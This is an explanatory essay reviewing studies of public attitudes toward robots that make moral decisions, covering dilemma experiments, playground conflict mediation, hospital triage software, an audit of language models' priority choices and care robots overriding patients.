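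The results for permission are mixed. Before participants learned what the inspector did, Komatsu and colleagues asked them whether opening the chute was morally permissible. In Japan, 50.6% said yes for the robot and 39.7% for the human. In the United States, the figures were nearly the same, at 54.8% and 56.8%. A 2015 American study, the first in this line of research, seemed to show that people expect robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person for several. When Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed its data from 127 participants, 73.5% permitted the robot to switch the train and 65.4% permitted the human to, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

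These answers concern only the act. In the mine story, the robot has no supervisor to call, whereas every poster in Karlsruhe showed a situation in which the robot could turn to a human. The story also guarantees that the four miners will die if the robot does nothing. Participants did not have to wonder whether the robot had understood the situation.

When the story includes a chain of command, the pattern can reverse. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz asked 720 people about a missile strike that would stop a suicide bombing but might kill a child. Commanders have approved the strike, and a human pilot, an autonomous drone or a bodiless AI then launches or cancels it. Participants blamed the human more than the machines for cancelling. In two follow-up experiments, they considered the launch about equally obligatory for the pilot, the drone and the AI, so they did not hold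 them to different standards.

Malle and colleagues think people saw the pilot as part of the military hierarchy, which made it harder to justify going against the approved decision and easier to justify carrying it out. When the researchers gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5, though that drop narrowly missed statistical significance. They also excluded 51% of those who read about the drone in the first experiment, because these people did not accept it as a moral agent. Still, the result is a reason to doubt the simple claim that people blame robots for inaction. People might not blame a hospital robot much for waiting if it had standing orders to wait for a doctor.

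### Does the robot's appearance matter?

Malle and Scheutz used identical text for two of their robots and changed only the drawings. People blamed the machine-like robot 7.4 points more for leaving the train alone than for switching it. They blamed the humanlike robot 10.3 points less for leaving the train alone than for switching it, which was similar to how they judged the repairman. Malle and Scheutz tentatively concluded that people find it more acceptable for a robot to sacrifice one person for several if it looks mechanical.

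The evidence for this is weak. Malle and Scheutz found a reliable difference between the mechanical robot and the human, but none between the humanlike robot and the human. When they compared the two robots directly, the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine. People also blamed the bodiless AI in a humanlike pattern, which the researchers could not readily explain.

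Other researchers have found different effects. In *Should Moral Decisions be Different for Human and Artificial Cognitive Agents?* (2016), Hristova and Grinberg found that a humanoid robot got less blame for its choices than either a human or an automated system, although Komatsu and colleagues point out that the sample was small. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023), participants condemned a sacrifice less when a human or a non-creepy robot made it, and their approval was highest for creepy robots that did nothing. Komatsu and colleagues asked their own participants which of six pictured robots most resembled the one they had imagined while reading, and the answers were unrelated to what they permitted or blamed.

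So a robot's appearance may well affect people's judgments, but nobody can yet say in which direction. These studies can't show how visitors to Karlsruhe would have judged Pepper in the playground or NAO in the road.

### A rescue on a frozen lake

*Socially Assistive Robots as Decision Makers in the Wild* (Ahmed, Cosio and colleagues, 2023) reports on five workshops in which 30 participants designed a robot to accompany people on nature trips. One group invented a robot called Zeus, which scans a frozen lake and advises its user not to walk on it. The user doesn't trust the advice and goes anyway. Zeus accepts this and doesn't bring it up again, but stays nearby. When the ice breaks and the user starts to drown, Zeus throws a buoy and drags the user ashore.

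In the story, the user decides while the danger is only a prediction, but the robot acts without asking once the user is in the water. Visitors in Karlsruhe drew a similar distinction between the road and the playground, except that Zeus had also seen the danger coming. Ahmed and colleagues seem ambivalent about Zeus's restraint. They praise it for respecting the user's opinion, but they also say that it failed to understand the user and gave its warning in a way that didn't attract enough attention.

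Another group imagined a robot that wakes its user at night because it has sensed danger. The group meant this as an example of a mistake, and Ahmed and colleagues conclude that people can't trust such a robot's judgment in every situation. A camper can put up with one false alarm but might switch the robot off after the third.

Mital and colleagues cite these workshops as evidence that people expect robots to act quickly and on their own in clear danger, and to be more cautious when the risk is lower. The workshops fit that idea but are weak evidence for it. The participants were designing a product and making up stories about it, and Ahmed and colleagues did not measure how many of them wanted a robot to act in which circumstances. A story in which the robot misjudged the ice might have suggested a different rule.

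### What makes immediate action acceptable

People seem most willing to let a robot act at once when the danger is obvious, the robot has little to interpret, and waiting for a human would cause irreversible harm. The child in the road and the user in the lake meet all three conditions. The playground fight meets them only in part, because a minute's delay would probably mean a bruise or a bloody nose, and the robot would first have to work out whether the children are playing.

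Urgency alone isn't enough to make people want a robot to act at once. Both patients on the hospital poster needed urgent care, and waiting for a doctor could have harmed either of them, but several visitors still wouldn't let the robot choose between them. No sensor could have determined whose claim was stronger. Nor do people judge such choices only by how many are saved. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, in which doing nothing was not an option. Participants thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued two people who had caused the accident. To meet that standard, a robot would have to work out who was to blame during the rescue. Separate experiments have examined the larger question of how people want hospitals to rank patients.

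It also matters whether acting harms someone else. In the mine, the danger is certain and there is no time to wait, but only about half of the participants in the 2021 chute experiment permitted the robot to act, because a miner would die as a result. By contrast, stopping a child at the kerb only frightens the child, and if the child was about to stop anyway, an apology is usually enough.

The danger must also be obvious to the people nearby. A parent who doesn't see the car will think Pepper grabbed the child for no reason. Sometimes the robot doesn't have to choose between acting and waiting, as when visitors suggested a spoken warning in the playground. A robot can shout and call a teacher at the same time, without touching anyone.

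None of these studies varied the conditions one at a time, so the relative importance of each is unknown. An easy first step would be to change the hospital poster to show a single patient who had stopped breathing, with a defibrillator within NAO's reach and no doctor in sight. The situation would still be urgent, but the robot would not have to choose between two people. If visitors still wanted it to wait, their reason would have to be something other than an objection to ranking lives.

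## Should a robot step into a fight between schoolchildren?

A fight at break is a harder case for a robot than a child in the road, because the right response depends so much on understanding the children. It is also less urgent, since it rarely puts a life at risk and a teacher who arrives two minutes late can usually still sort it out. Two nine-year-old boys rolling on the ground may be playing. Children who play-fight tend to laugh, take turns being on top and stay together afterwards, but play can turn into a real fight within seconds, and a boy may laugh to save face while the other hurts him. If the fight is real, the boy on top may be defending himself. A teacher who knows that classmates have teased him for weeks will see the fight differently from a new teacher. Someone also has to explain to both boys' parents what happened and why the school reacted as it did.

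Schools may still want help. *Multi-stakeholder insights for designing and implementing safe, effective, and accessible social robots* lists teacher shortages among the burdens robots might ease, and a school short of teachers may also be short of adults in the playground. A robot could watch, say something, fetch an adult, help the children to talk, or pull them apart.

### Watching

A robot can only help if it can follow two fast-moving children, often with others in the way, and work out what they are doing. In *A social robot mediator to foster collaboration and inclusion among children*, Gillet, van den Bos and Leite describe a robot for a calmer setting, which continuously estimated how well a group of children was collaborating and acted on the estimate. They tested it with 39 children, 13 of whom had moved to Sweden within the previous two years. Collaboration in an organised session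 is probably much easier to measure than intent in a scuffle.

Teachers have doubted that robots can read children. *The case of classroom robots* (Serholt, Barendregt and colleagues, 2017) reports on twelve focus groups held in 2014 with 77 practising and trainee teachers in Sweden, Portugal and the UK. The discussions started from a story about Gwen, a robot tutor that uses a 12-year-old's voice, facial expression and distance from the table to work out that she is struggling with a map exercise. Participants objected that the way children express emotions varies with culture, age and the individual child. They also doubted that a robot could tell trouble with the exercise from trouble at home, which a teacher would find out by asking. A fight would be even harder to read because nobody can stop to ask the children what is wrong.

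Participants also worried about accurate monitoring. Schools already kept sensitive records, and many British classrooms had cameras, but participants found a permanent store of children's emotions more intrusive, especially because the children could not refuse. Some feared that the police, companies or the government might obtain it. Participants also wanted children to be free to make mistakes without being labelled, and a robot's record of who hit whom could easily lead to labelling. But one trainee questioned the point of a robot that notices a pupil is agitated and tells no one. Serholt and colleagues point out a contradiction, since participants wanted to protect pupils' privacy from outsiders but most also wanted teachers to have access to the data.

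### The European ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble gives much the same reason as the teachers did, that the systems are unreliable because emotional expression varies between cultures, between situations and even within one person. It adds that schools and employers have power over the people they would be monitoring. Gwen would probably now be illegal in Sweden and Portugal, though not under this law in the UK, which has left the EU.

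The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of moving. According to the preamble, a system may detect an obvious expression or gesture, such as a smile or a raised voice, as long as it doesn't infer an emotion from it. A playground robot could therefore register that one boy is shouting and the other is on the ground, but it could not infer from the shouting that the first boy is angry unless an exception applied.

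The Act's ban on inferring emotions prevents the robot from using one of the best clues for telling play from aggression, whether both children are enjoying themselves. The robot could still use the force of the blows, a child's attempts to get away, or the word "stop". It is less clear whether the robot may classify a scuffle as hostile, since hostility is partly an emotion and partly an intention. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes systems that infer intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions.

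The safety exception could apply to a fight, though the European Commission's guidelines interpret it narrowly, as a matter of protecting life and health. It could reasonably cover a robot that inferred emotions only to recognise a child in danger of serious injury, but probably not one that followed pupils' moods all day to predict quarrels. The medical exception would hardly help the second robot, because ordinary playground supervision is not treatment. A court could interpret the exceptions differently. Even where an exception lifts the ban, it doesn't make the robot any better at reading faces.

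### Speaking up and fetching an adult

A robot needs much less understanding to ask two boys "Are you all right?" than to step into their fight. If they are playing, the question interrupts them for only a few seconds. But asking only works if the boys listen. Serholt and colleagues cite an earlier study in which children kept abusing a robot even though it cried out for them to stop. Two boys who are fighting have even less reason to obey, and children will soon ignore a robot that interrupts every wrestling match.

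Fetching an adult is the easiest option to defend. Mital and colleagues report that visitors to the Karlsruhe exhibit suggested it, and it fits what specialists have said about child protection more broadly. For *Expert Insights on Robots for Safeguarding Children*, Levinson, Abbasi and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight experts in robotics, child technology, psychology and psychiatry. The experts agreed that robots should not be responsible for judgement calls, but saw ways robots could be a valuable addition to a team that keeps children safe.

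Even this robot has to judge when to fetch someone. If it reacts to every scuffle, the teacher on duty will stop coming. If it reacts too rarely, staff may assume all is well when it is silent. Some teachers in the 2014 focus groups feared that colleagues would become passive and leave too much to a robot, and a playground alarm could easily have that effect. Some also thought that pupils who knew about the monitoring would lose trust. Calling for help is also no use if nobody is free to come, and the choice is then between letting the children fight and having the robot do more.

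### Mediating between the children

Researchers have tested only one of these interventions, mediation, on real quarrels. In *Stop. I See a Conflict Happening*, Shen, Slovak and Jung (2018) had 32 pairs of children aged three to six play for 50 minutes with Keepon, a robot about 27 centimetres tall. Keepon can nod, rock and bounce, but it stayed in its place on the table during the experiment.

Travers (2018) reports in *How a Social Robot Helped Kids Fight Less* that the researchers deliberately provoked the quarrels by putting out only one of certain important pieces, such as a single ice cream cone in a toy set or a single controller for a remote-control car. They randomly assigned the pairs to two conditions. In both, Keepon led the session and announced when to change activities. In the mediation condition, it also interrupted disputes over toys with "Stop. I see a conflict happening",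 asked the children to think of a way for all of them to get what they wanted, and made suggestions if they had no plan.

The robot's prompts followed a procedure from Teaching Students to be Peacemakers, a conflict negotiation programme. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) gives examples of the steps, such as children saying what they want and why, or how they feel. The robot therefore did not have to decide who had grabbed the cone first.

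When Keepon mediated, children were about four times as likely to resolve a conflict constructively, for example by taking turns, trading or playing rock-paper-scissors. Travers gives only the ratio, so the rise could be from 10% to 40% of conflicts or from 20% to 80%. Some children later went back to the robot for help and then settled their disputes faster. Shen and colleagues concluded that a key function of a robot mediator is to flag the start of a conflict.

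A person in another room watched through Keepon's cameras, listened through its microphone and controlled what it did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that young children respond to a robot's prompts, but it doesn't show that a robot can recognise a quarrel. An experimenter also stayed in the room throughout, which may have kept the children calmer, and most of the children came from middle- or high-income families. There was no condition in which an adult gave the same prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the robot did better or worse than a teacher would have. A dispute between four-year-olds over a plastic cone is also very different from a fight between ten-year-olds who have disliked each other for months.

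Older people may react differently to an interruption. *Exploring Socially Assistive Peer Mediation Robots for Teaching Conflict Resolution* (Shrestha, Dukkipati and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment with university students in which a remotely controlled robot intervened in team conflicts and made the teams more aware of the conflict. That awareness might help a team that is avoiding an argument, but children who are fighting already know they are in conflict.

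The newest work mostly avoids the problem by using robots before a quarrel starts. Shrestha and colleagues reversed the roles by having twelve American pupils aged 9 to 11 follow a script in which they helped two characters settle a dispute. Two small robots played the characters for six of the pupils, while the other six heard the same kind of voices and saw pictures on a tablet. Most pupils liked the activity, and some said it had taught them how to help friends in a conflict. But their quiz scores did not show that they had learned about mediation, and the robot and tablet groups did not differ significantly in their scores or in how pupils saw their own behaviour. With six pupils in each group, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

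Robots did better in a larger experiment with 52 pupils in Chicago. The University of Chicago's *To teach social-emotional skills, does a robot need to pretend* reports that pupils who had lessons with a robot mastered social and emotional concepts better than those who had only their usual classes. Some robots talked about invented feelings and experiences, while others said that they had no feelings or friends. Pupils improved with both kinds, and those with the factual robots often made more use of the lesson's vocabulary. A robot mediator may therefore not need to pretend that fighting makes it sad. The researchers see such robots as a supplement to teachers, and the lessons did not require a robot to judge what a real child had just done to another.

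### Separating them by force

There is almost no direct evidence on whether people would accept a robot that pulls children apart. Karlsruhe's playground poster included the question, but we can't tell from the notes how many visitors were in favour. The teachers in the focus groups discussed a tutor, and Keepon's mediation was entirely verbal, so support for a robot that talks to children isn't evidence that people would accept one that grabs them.

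NAO is far too light to separate two fighting boys, who would probably knock it over. A robot strong enough to hold a struggling ten-year-old would also be strong enough to injure one, so it would need to judge how hard to grip and when to let go. It would also have to choose which boy to hold, because if it restrained the one defending himself, the other could keep hitting him.

A refusal is hard to interpret because someone who says that NAO should not separate the children may object in principle to a machine using force on a child, or may simply think that NAO, which is knee-high, is too small to do it. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking whether a robot that can separate children safely should do so. If most parents still said no, making robots more capable would not change their minds.

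### Authority and responsibility

The 2014 focus groups suggest that many teachers would not want a robot to step into a fight. Participants mostly saw the robot as a tool under the teacher's control, and one British trainee said that robots could help but "ultimately they shouldn't be allowed to make choices". Several mentioned robots disciplining children as something that might happen under a dictatorship. Others worried that children would treat robots as servants and then treat people the same way. Some expected pupils to believe the robot if it contradicted the teacher, which would be awkward if each child blamed the other for a fight.

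Parents may well share these concerns. In *Moral considerations on social robots in education*, a Dutch team (Smakman and colleagues, 2021) compared the views of 118 focus group participants on 17 moral values. Every group saw robots as a potentially valuable tool for education, and teachers, parents and policymakers often had similar considerations. They could still disagree about whether a robot should tell a child off, even if they agree about one that helps with spelling.

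For *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, Nääs, Thellman and Ziemke (2025) asked 271 people in Sweden, most of them aged 18 to 25, what mental abilities they wanted in one of six kinds of robot. For a robot that acts as a teacher and supervisor, abilities such as reasoning logically, explaining decisions and disapproving of immoral actions averaged just over 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. Feelings such as happiness and pain averaged about 28. These respondents seem to want a supervising robot that can object to bad behaviour, but the ratings don't show whether they would let it act on that objection. One respondent wrote that "individuals" who cannot be held accountable should not make moral decisions.

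Children's own views of a robot's authority are harder to establish. Most children who met Keepon were delighted with it, but a child can enjoy a robot's company without accepting that it has the right to tell them what to do.

Teachers expected to be blamed for any problems. "It is always going to be your fault if something goes wrong," said one trainee in the UK. Most participants accepted that teachers would have to manage pupils' physical safety around a robot, but they didn't want to look after the robot as well. A few thought the programmer might be responsible if bad programming made a robot teach things wrongly. Another trainee remarked that a teacher can tell a colleague not to call pupils stupid, but can't have that conversation with a robot.

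A teacher calling the two boys' parents would need to know why the robot waited, or why it held one boy and let go of the other. Serholt and colleagues therefore want teachers to be able to examine how a robot reaches its interpretations. A detailed log would help the teacher explain what the robot did, but it would also be a lasting record of a nine-year-old's behavior in a fight, the kind of record these teachers feared.

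## Should a robot decide which patient is treated first?

If a hospital ranks a patient too low, the patient may wait for months or get worse before anyone notices. Software that helps with the ranking already exists. Developers in South Korea used the records of more than 11 million patients to train a program that picks out high-risk cases in emergency departments. Some of the most detailed evidence on whether the public would let such a program decide comes from Britain. It is about software and waiting lists for routine care, so it is only a starting point for judging a robot in an emergency department.

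### What people expect of staff and of software

In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024) asked UK residents whether human staff or an "autonomous computer program" should decide how to prioritise patients. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

They began with 50 people, who wrote a sentence or two about what a program might do better than a clinician in triage, and what a clinician might do better. The table shows how many mentioned each quality, in per cent:

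| Quality | Program does it better | Clinician does it better |
|---|---|---|
| Speed or efficiency | 46 | 0 |
| Freedom from bias | 24 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 12 | 8 |
| Knowledge or experience | 16 | 22 |
| Deep or flexible thinking | 2 | 44 |
| Empathy or compassion | 0 | 34 |
| Communication | 0 | 28 |
| Examining the patient in person | 0 | 22 |

Accuracy appears in both columns. Asked a further question, 20% also gave possible errors as a reason not to let a program assess them, and one participant feared that a mistake in the code "could go unchecked". A robot might do better than a program on the last row, because with a camera and a thermometer it could carry out part of the examination itself.

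The researchers turned these answers into a questionnaire, added some items from earlier research, and analysed the responses of 771 people. Half rated the abilities of human staff and half rated those of a program. The researchers grouped items that people tended to answer alike into four qualities: flexible thinking and communication, emotional experience (such as feeling compassion, guilt or pain), freedom from bias, and freedom from error. Answers from another 589 people fitted the same four. Speed is not among them, although participants had named it most often as a program's strength, so the later experiments may understate how attractive a program would be to someone on a waiting list.

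On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated human staff 3.41 points higher than programs for emotional experience and 1.34 points higher for thinking and communication. They rated programs 0.90 points higher for avoiding errors and 0.56 points higher for avoiding bias. Participants may overestimate how well programs avoid bias. Rolison and colleagues point out that a program that learns from patient records can copy or even exaggerate the unequal treatment in them.

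Participants also rated how permissible it was for staff or a program to make decisions about waiting lists. Human staff averaged 3.95 and programs 2.93, where 3 is neutral, so the participants clearly preferred humans but on average hardly objected to a program. People who credited the program with more flexible thinking and better communication also found its decisions more permissible, while crediting it with feelings made no reliable difference.

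### How many stars make up for not being human?

The next experiment measured how much each quality counts. Participants imagined that anyone who needs specialist care, such as physiotherapy, has to go through one of 40 referral centres, which decide whom the specialist sees first. Half read that human staff ran the centres, and half that a computer program did. An independent panel had given each centre between one and five stars for each of the four qualities. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that it was appropriate for that centre to make decisions about waiting lists.

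The star ratings varied almost independently of one another, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each. They analysed the answers of 300 people after leaving out 71 who misunderstood the descriptions or missed who was running the centres.

At the same star rating, human centres scored 0.31 points higher than program centres. This is less than a third of the gap in the questionnaire study, where participants had no information about performance, although the two studies worded the permission question differently. The effect of an extra star did not differ reliably between humans and programs, so participants seem to have applied much the same standards to both.

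If each quality stands for the number of stars by which the program beats the humans, the results amount to a simple formula:

program's lead = (0.40 × errors) + (0.31 × bias) + (0.22 × thinking and communication) + (0.14 × emotional experience) − 0.31

Dividing 0.31 by the value of one star shows how many extra stars a program needs on a single quality to draw level, if it matches the humans on the other three:

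| Quality | Value of one star | Extra stars needed | Most it can gain from a three-star start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from error | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Freedom from bias | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Thinking and communication | 0.22 | 1.41 | 0.44 |
| Emotional experience | 0.14 | 2.21 | 0.28 |

Centres only get whole stars, so one extra star is enough for errors or bias, and two are enough for thinking and communication. Emotional experience would take more than two, but a program that starts with an average three stars can only gain two before reaching the maximum, which leaves it 0.03 points short. If both centres had started with two stars, the program could have gained three, worth 0.42 points, and overtaken the humans.

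A shortfall of 0.03 is tiny, and another sample might reverse it. The more reliable finding is that emotional experience counts for only about a third as much as avoiding errors. Participants also doubted that a program could have emotional experience, rating its plausibility 1.95 out of 5, compared with 4.00 for human staff.

A more realistic program would be very accurate and cold. With five stars for avoiding errors, one for emotional experience and three for everything else, it gains 0.80 points for accuracy and loses 0.28 for coldness, which puts it 0.21 points ahead of an average human centre. People might well accept such a program for physiotherapy appointments. But the calculation assumes that every star for a given quality is worth the same, and participants might react more strongly to a centre's first star than to its fourth.

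The average human centre scored only 2.90, slightly below neutral, so a program that matches it still has little approval. Even a program with five stars for avoiding errors and three for everything else scored 3.39, between "neither" and "agree".

### Direct comparisons

In a further experiment, 153 participants compared a program with human staff, as a hospital would when considering whether to buy one. They read how the program had performed relative to the staff, from much worse to much better, on every quality except emotional experience. Then they rated who should make the decisions, from −3 (human staff) to +3 (the program).

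When humans and the program performed equally, participants slightly preferred humans, with an average of −0.24. If the program was better on one quality and equal on the other two, they preferred the program, with averages of +0.33 for errors, +0.24 for thinking and communication, and +0.22 for bias. If it was much better on one quality, the averages were +0.89, +0.71 and +0.67, which are still mild preferences on a scale that goes up to 3.

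Rolison and colleagues left out emotional experience because it had counted for so little in the star experiment. That was reasonable, but it may have helped the program, because people think humans are furthest ahead in emotional experience.

The last experiment, with 310 participants, tested whether it matters who makes the rules. Half the participants read that the referral centres had to follow strict predetermined rules, and half read that the centres had to work out their own. This made no reliable difference, although the researchers thought people might lean further towards humans when the centres made their own rules, because the decision-maker would then also decide what counts as a good reason to go first. Participants again slightly preferred humans when humans and the program performed equally (−0.27), and again preferred the program when it was better on just one quality.

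In each version, human staff and programs had the same freedom, so nobody compared a program that makes its own rules with staff who follow official ones. The results therefore don't show that people accept a machine choosing its own criteria. Participants also expected centres that made their own rules to be more biased and to make more mistakes, which may have put them off both the staff and the programs there.

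These results conflict with earlier experiments, cited by Rolison and colleagues, in which people preferred a doctor's assessment even when they read that a program performed better overall. Rolison and colleagues suggest that people may become more open to a program when they can see exactly what it does better. The results may also differ because the referral centres dealt with patients in general. In the earlier experiments, people resisted the program less when it assessed an average person instead of themselves. The British participants might have been less open to a program if their own place in the queue had been at stake.

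People's good opinion of a machine may also be more fragile than the experiments suggest. Rolison and colleagues cite evidence that people lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a human after seeing both make a mistake, even if the algorithm still performs better. In the experiments, the panel's verdict was final and nobody saw a patient come to harm.

### From waiting lists to emergencies

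The main limit of the British study is that its scenario involved non-emergency care, where no patient would have died because someone else went first. A person who waits too long for physiotherapy may suffer for months, but there is usually time to notice and correct the mistake, whereas a patient with a ruptured artery may have only minutes.

In the 2021 American survey, more than nine in ten respondents wanted a human to make triage decisions in emergency rooms. This result could be compatible with the apparently much milder British objection, because a forced choice doesn't measure how strong a preference is. If every participant in the direct comparisons had preferred human staff by a quarter of a point, a forced choice would have shown 100% in favour of humans. Rojahn and colleagues also didn't tell respondents how well the doctor or the computer performed, so the survey can't show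 how many would have switched to a computer that made fewer mistakes.

The question and the item that ranked near the bottom in the European survey were both about triage by urgency. But the visitors to the Karlsruhe exhibit who rejected a robot's authority over life and death were responding to a case in which resources were scarce.

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has worked on triage in far more dangerous conditions through its In the Moment programme, which is about matching triage systems to human decision-makers. Rojahn and colleagues describe DARPA's aim as replacing human judgement in stressful, fast-changing emergencies, partly in the hope of removing human bias. Those goals conflict to some extent, because a system that closely matches an experienced medic will probably share the medic's biases. Experienced medics may also disagree about whether to start with the most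 badly injured or with those most likely to survive, so choosing which medic the system should resemble is already a moral decision about triage.

Rojahn and colleagues also write that many relatives of people who die want to know that whoever made the decision did their best or feels regret. A machine's decision can seem like cold calculation, so accuracy alone might not satisfy them.

### Should the machine count lives or consider guilt?

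Even if people let a robot choose between patients, someone would still have to tell it whom to treat first. One obvious rule is to save as many people as possible. In the mine experiments, the alternative to following this rule was to do nothing. The experiments therefore can't show whether people want a robot to follow the rule, because people may simply dislike a robot that doesn't act.

Jukka Sundvall and colleagues avoided this problem in *Innocence over utilitarianism* (2023) by making the rescuer act in every version. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat. All three fall into the water and drift apart, and a lifeguard has time to reach either the fisherman or the two who caused the accident. The lifeguard is a human in some versions and a robot in others. Participants read whom the lifeguard saved and rated the decision on statements such as "The decision is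 morally acceptable", which the researchers averaged into an approval score from 1 to 7.

In the first experiment, run in Finland in 2017 with 216 people, participants approved of the robot 1.01 points more when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the two motorboaters. For the human lifeguard, the difference was only 0.31 points and could have been due to chance. People seemed willing to forgive a human for saving either party, but they wanted the robot to save the innocent fisherman, even if one more person died.

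Two more experiments, with 186 and 266 visitors to a Helsinki library, varied the robot's appearance and its ability to decide for itself. Participants disapproved of a humanlike android for saving the motorboaters whether or not it could make independent decisions. They disapproved of a floating drone for the same choice only when the story gave it a humanlike ability to decide for itself. These results fit the idea that people hold a robot to stricter standards if it seems to have a mind, but the evidence is thin because the difference between the agents was only just statistically significant in all three experiments, with p-values of about 0.04.

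A fourth experiment, with 446 participants, found no such difference. The lifeguard could save either the innocent fisherman or a single guilty motorboater, so saving the fisherman no longer meant one more death. Participants strongly preferred saving him, whoever the lifeguard was. The motorboater's social status affected their judgments too, but much less than his guilt did.

Sundvall and colleagues again found a preference for saving the innocent in a web survey of about 19,000 people. In the final experiment, with 915 participants, everyone in the water was equally guilty or equally innocent, and participants preferred the lifeguard to save the larger number. So people seem to care how many are saved, but guilt can outweigh that. Across the experiments, participants judged robots more harshly than humans mainly when the lifeguard made the worst choice available.

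A hospital could hardly adopt this rule. If an ambulance brings in a drunk driver and the pedestrian he hit, emergency staff normally treat whoever is in greater medical danger first, even if that is the driver. A robot that followed the preferences in the lifeguard story might treat the pedestrian first even if the driver was in greater danger. Sundvall and colleagues did not test a hospital scenario, where people may expect staff to ignore guilt. They also asked only how well the robot had decided, not whether a robot should have made the decision.

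The British participants wanted referral centres to be free of bias, which the researchers defined partly as "treating all patients the same". The lifeguard experiments suggest that some people would make an exception for patients who caused their own injuries, and may not consider this bias. A hospital that promised an unbiased robot would have to say which facts about patients the robot should ignore.

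### What language models do when they have to choose

Some newer robots use a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to hold conversations and plan their actions. The model may favour certain people even if nobody writes a rule about whom to help first. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) tested four models for this. They used only text, without a physical robot, and all four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) are now several generations old.

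Each model played a robot that had to choose which side to help first. In the care scenarios, it chose between three residents with dementia and one, between a distressed child and a distressed grandparent, and between a chief executive and a homeless patient who both needed a rehabilitation session. Similar scenarios took place in schools and in public services such as hotels and transport. Nobody would die, but whoever had to wait would suffer some harm. Ng and Kasneci ran every scenario in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish with four styles of prompt, 100 times each, which produced 57,600 decisions.

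The audit compared its results with data from the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars, collected in 2016 and 2017. On balance, people in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico preferred to spare larger groups, younger people and people of higher status, but to different degrees. Americans, for example, cared much more about group size than the Japanese did. The audit tested whether the countries fell in the same order when ranked by the models' choices.

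For each pair of countries, Ng and Kasneci checked whether the model favoured the larger group (or the younger or higher-status person) more often in the country where people had the stronger preference. They subtracted the number of pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order, then divided by the total number of pairs, including ties. A score of 1 means the model got every pair right, and 0 means it got as many pairs right as wrong.

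| Model | Score | Scenario versions with the same answer all 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.315 | 32.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.069 | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.051 | 60.4% |
| All four models | 0.086 | 52.4% |

Only Mistral Large followed the differences between countries to any real extent. Naming the country in the prompt didn't help overall, and also asking the models to reason step by step made the score slightly worse. Adding examples of local tendencies raised the score to 0.319, but Ng and Kasneci had written those examples to match the Moral Machine data, so they nearly gave the models the answer. Even with these examples, the models got worse at reflecting how much each country cares about group size.

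The models' inconsistency should concern hospitals more than their poor handling of culture. GPT-4o chose the homeless patient over the chief executive every time in 9 of the 16 versions of that scenario. But when a celebrity and an ordinary traveller both needed a new ticket, it chose the celebrity every time in 14 of 16 versions. On the status dilemmas in English, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person in about 3% of runs and Gemini in about 90%. Two hospitals using different models could therefore treat the same patients in opposite orders.

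The audit always listed the larger group, the younger person or the higher-status person first, so some answers may reflect a tendency to pick the first option. Ng and Kasneci estimated that a modest bias of this kind would barely change their results, but they did not repeat the test with the options swapped. Preferences about fatal car crashes also may not carry over to a rehabilitation session.

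It is also doubtful that a robot should copy local preferences at all. In all four countries, that would mean giving some priority to people of higher status, which most hospitals would regard as discrimination. Ng and Kasneci do not recommend copying them. They use the data to detect differences, and let the people who use or regulate robots decide which priorities are acceptable.

### Ranking patients or choosing between lives?

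For routine care, people don't seem to object strongly to a machine ranking patients. The British participants were close to neutral about it before they knew how well the program performed, and they preferred the program once it did better than human staff on a single quality. Most people would probably call this a preference for human staff rather than a moral boundary.

People probably object more strongly to a machine choosing between lives, but the evidence can't confirm this. The American respondents rejected computer triage in emergency rooms although they were asked only about the order of treatment, so the objection isn't limited to cases in which someone goes without care. They may have been afraid of mistakes, which do more harm in an emergency. In that case, they might accept a machine with a proven record even there. Or they may have felt that no machine should make life-or-death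 decisions, however rarely it makes mistakes.

Researchers could find out by repeating the star experiment with three scenarios: a physiotherapy waiting list, a crowded emergency department, and two patients who need the last ventilator. If people mainly fear mistakes, stars for avoiding errors should count for more as the danger grows, and people should still prefer a good enough program to humans. If they object to a machine choosing between lives, the human advantage should grow until no number of stars can make up for it. With the weights from the waiting-list experiment, a program with five stars for everything gains 2.14 points on an average human centre. The human advantage in the ventilator scenario would have to be about seven times as large as it was for physiotherapy to outweigh that gain.

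## May a care robot override the person it cares for?

A care robot usually looks after one patient at a time, so the conflict it faces is between what that patient wants and what would be good for them, rather than between patients. For example, a patient might refuse a tablet, ask for a whisky against the doctor's advice, or skip a therapy session. Human carers usually start from patient autonomy, the patient's right to decide about their own body and treatment, but they sometimes override it. In the most drastic cases, psychiatric staff restrain or sedate a patient who might otherwise come to harm.

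### What care home residents feared

In interviews for Laakasuo and colleagues, 30 Finnish care home residents, aged 80 on average, heard a story in which a robot nurse medicates a patient by force. Most reacted with aversion or fear, and many focused so much on the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Residents who still managed most of their daily lives felt more threatened than a few who needed the most care and supposed they would get used to anything.

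The residents disagreed about whether a human nurse would have been better. Some found the idea of a human nurse doing it even more unnerving, because she would know she was violating the patient's autonomy. Many others said that a patient could at least ask a human nurse for her reasons or appeal to her sympathy. A 73-year-old woman added that a human nurse could go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant.

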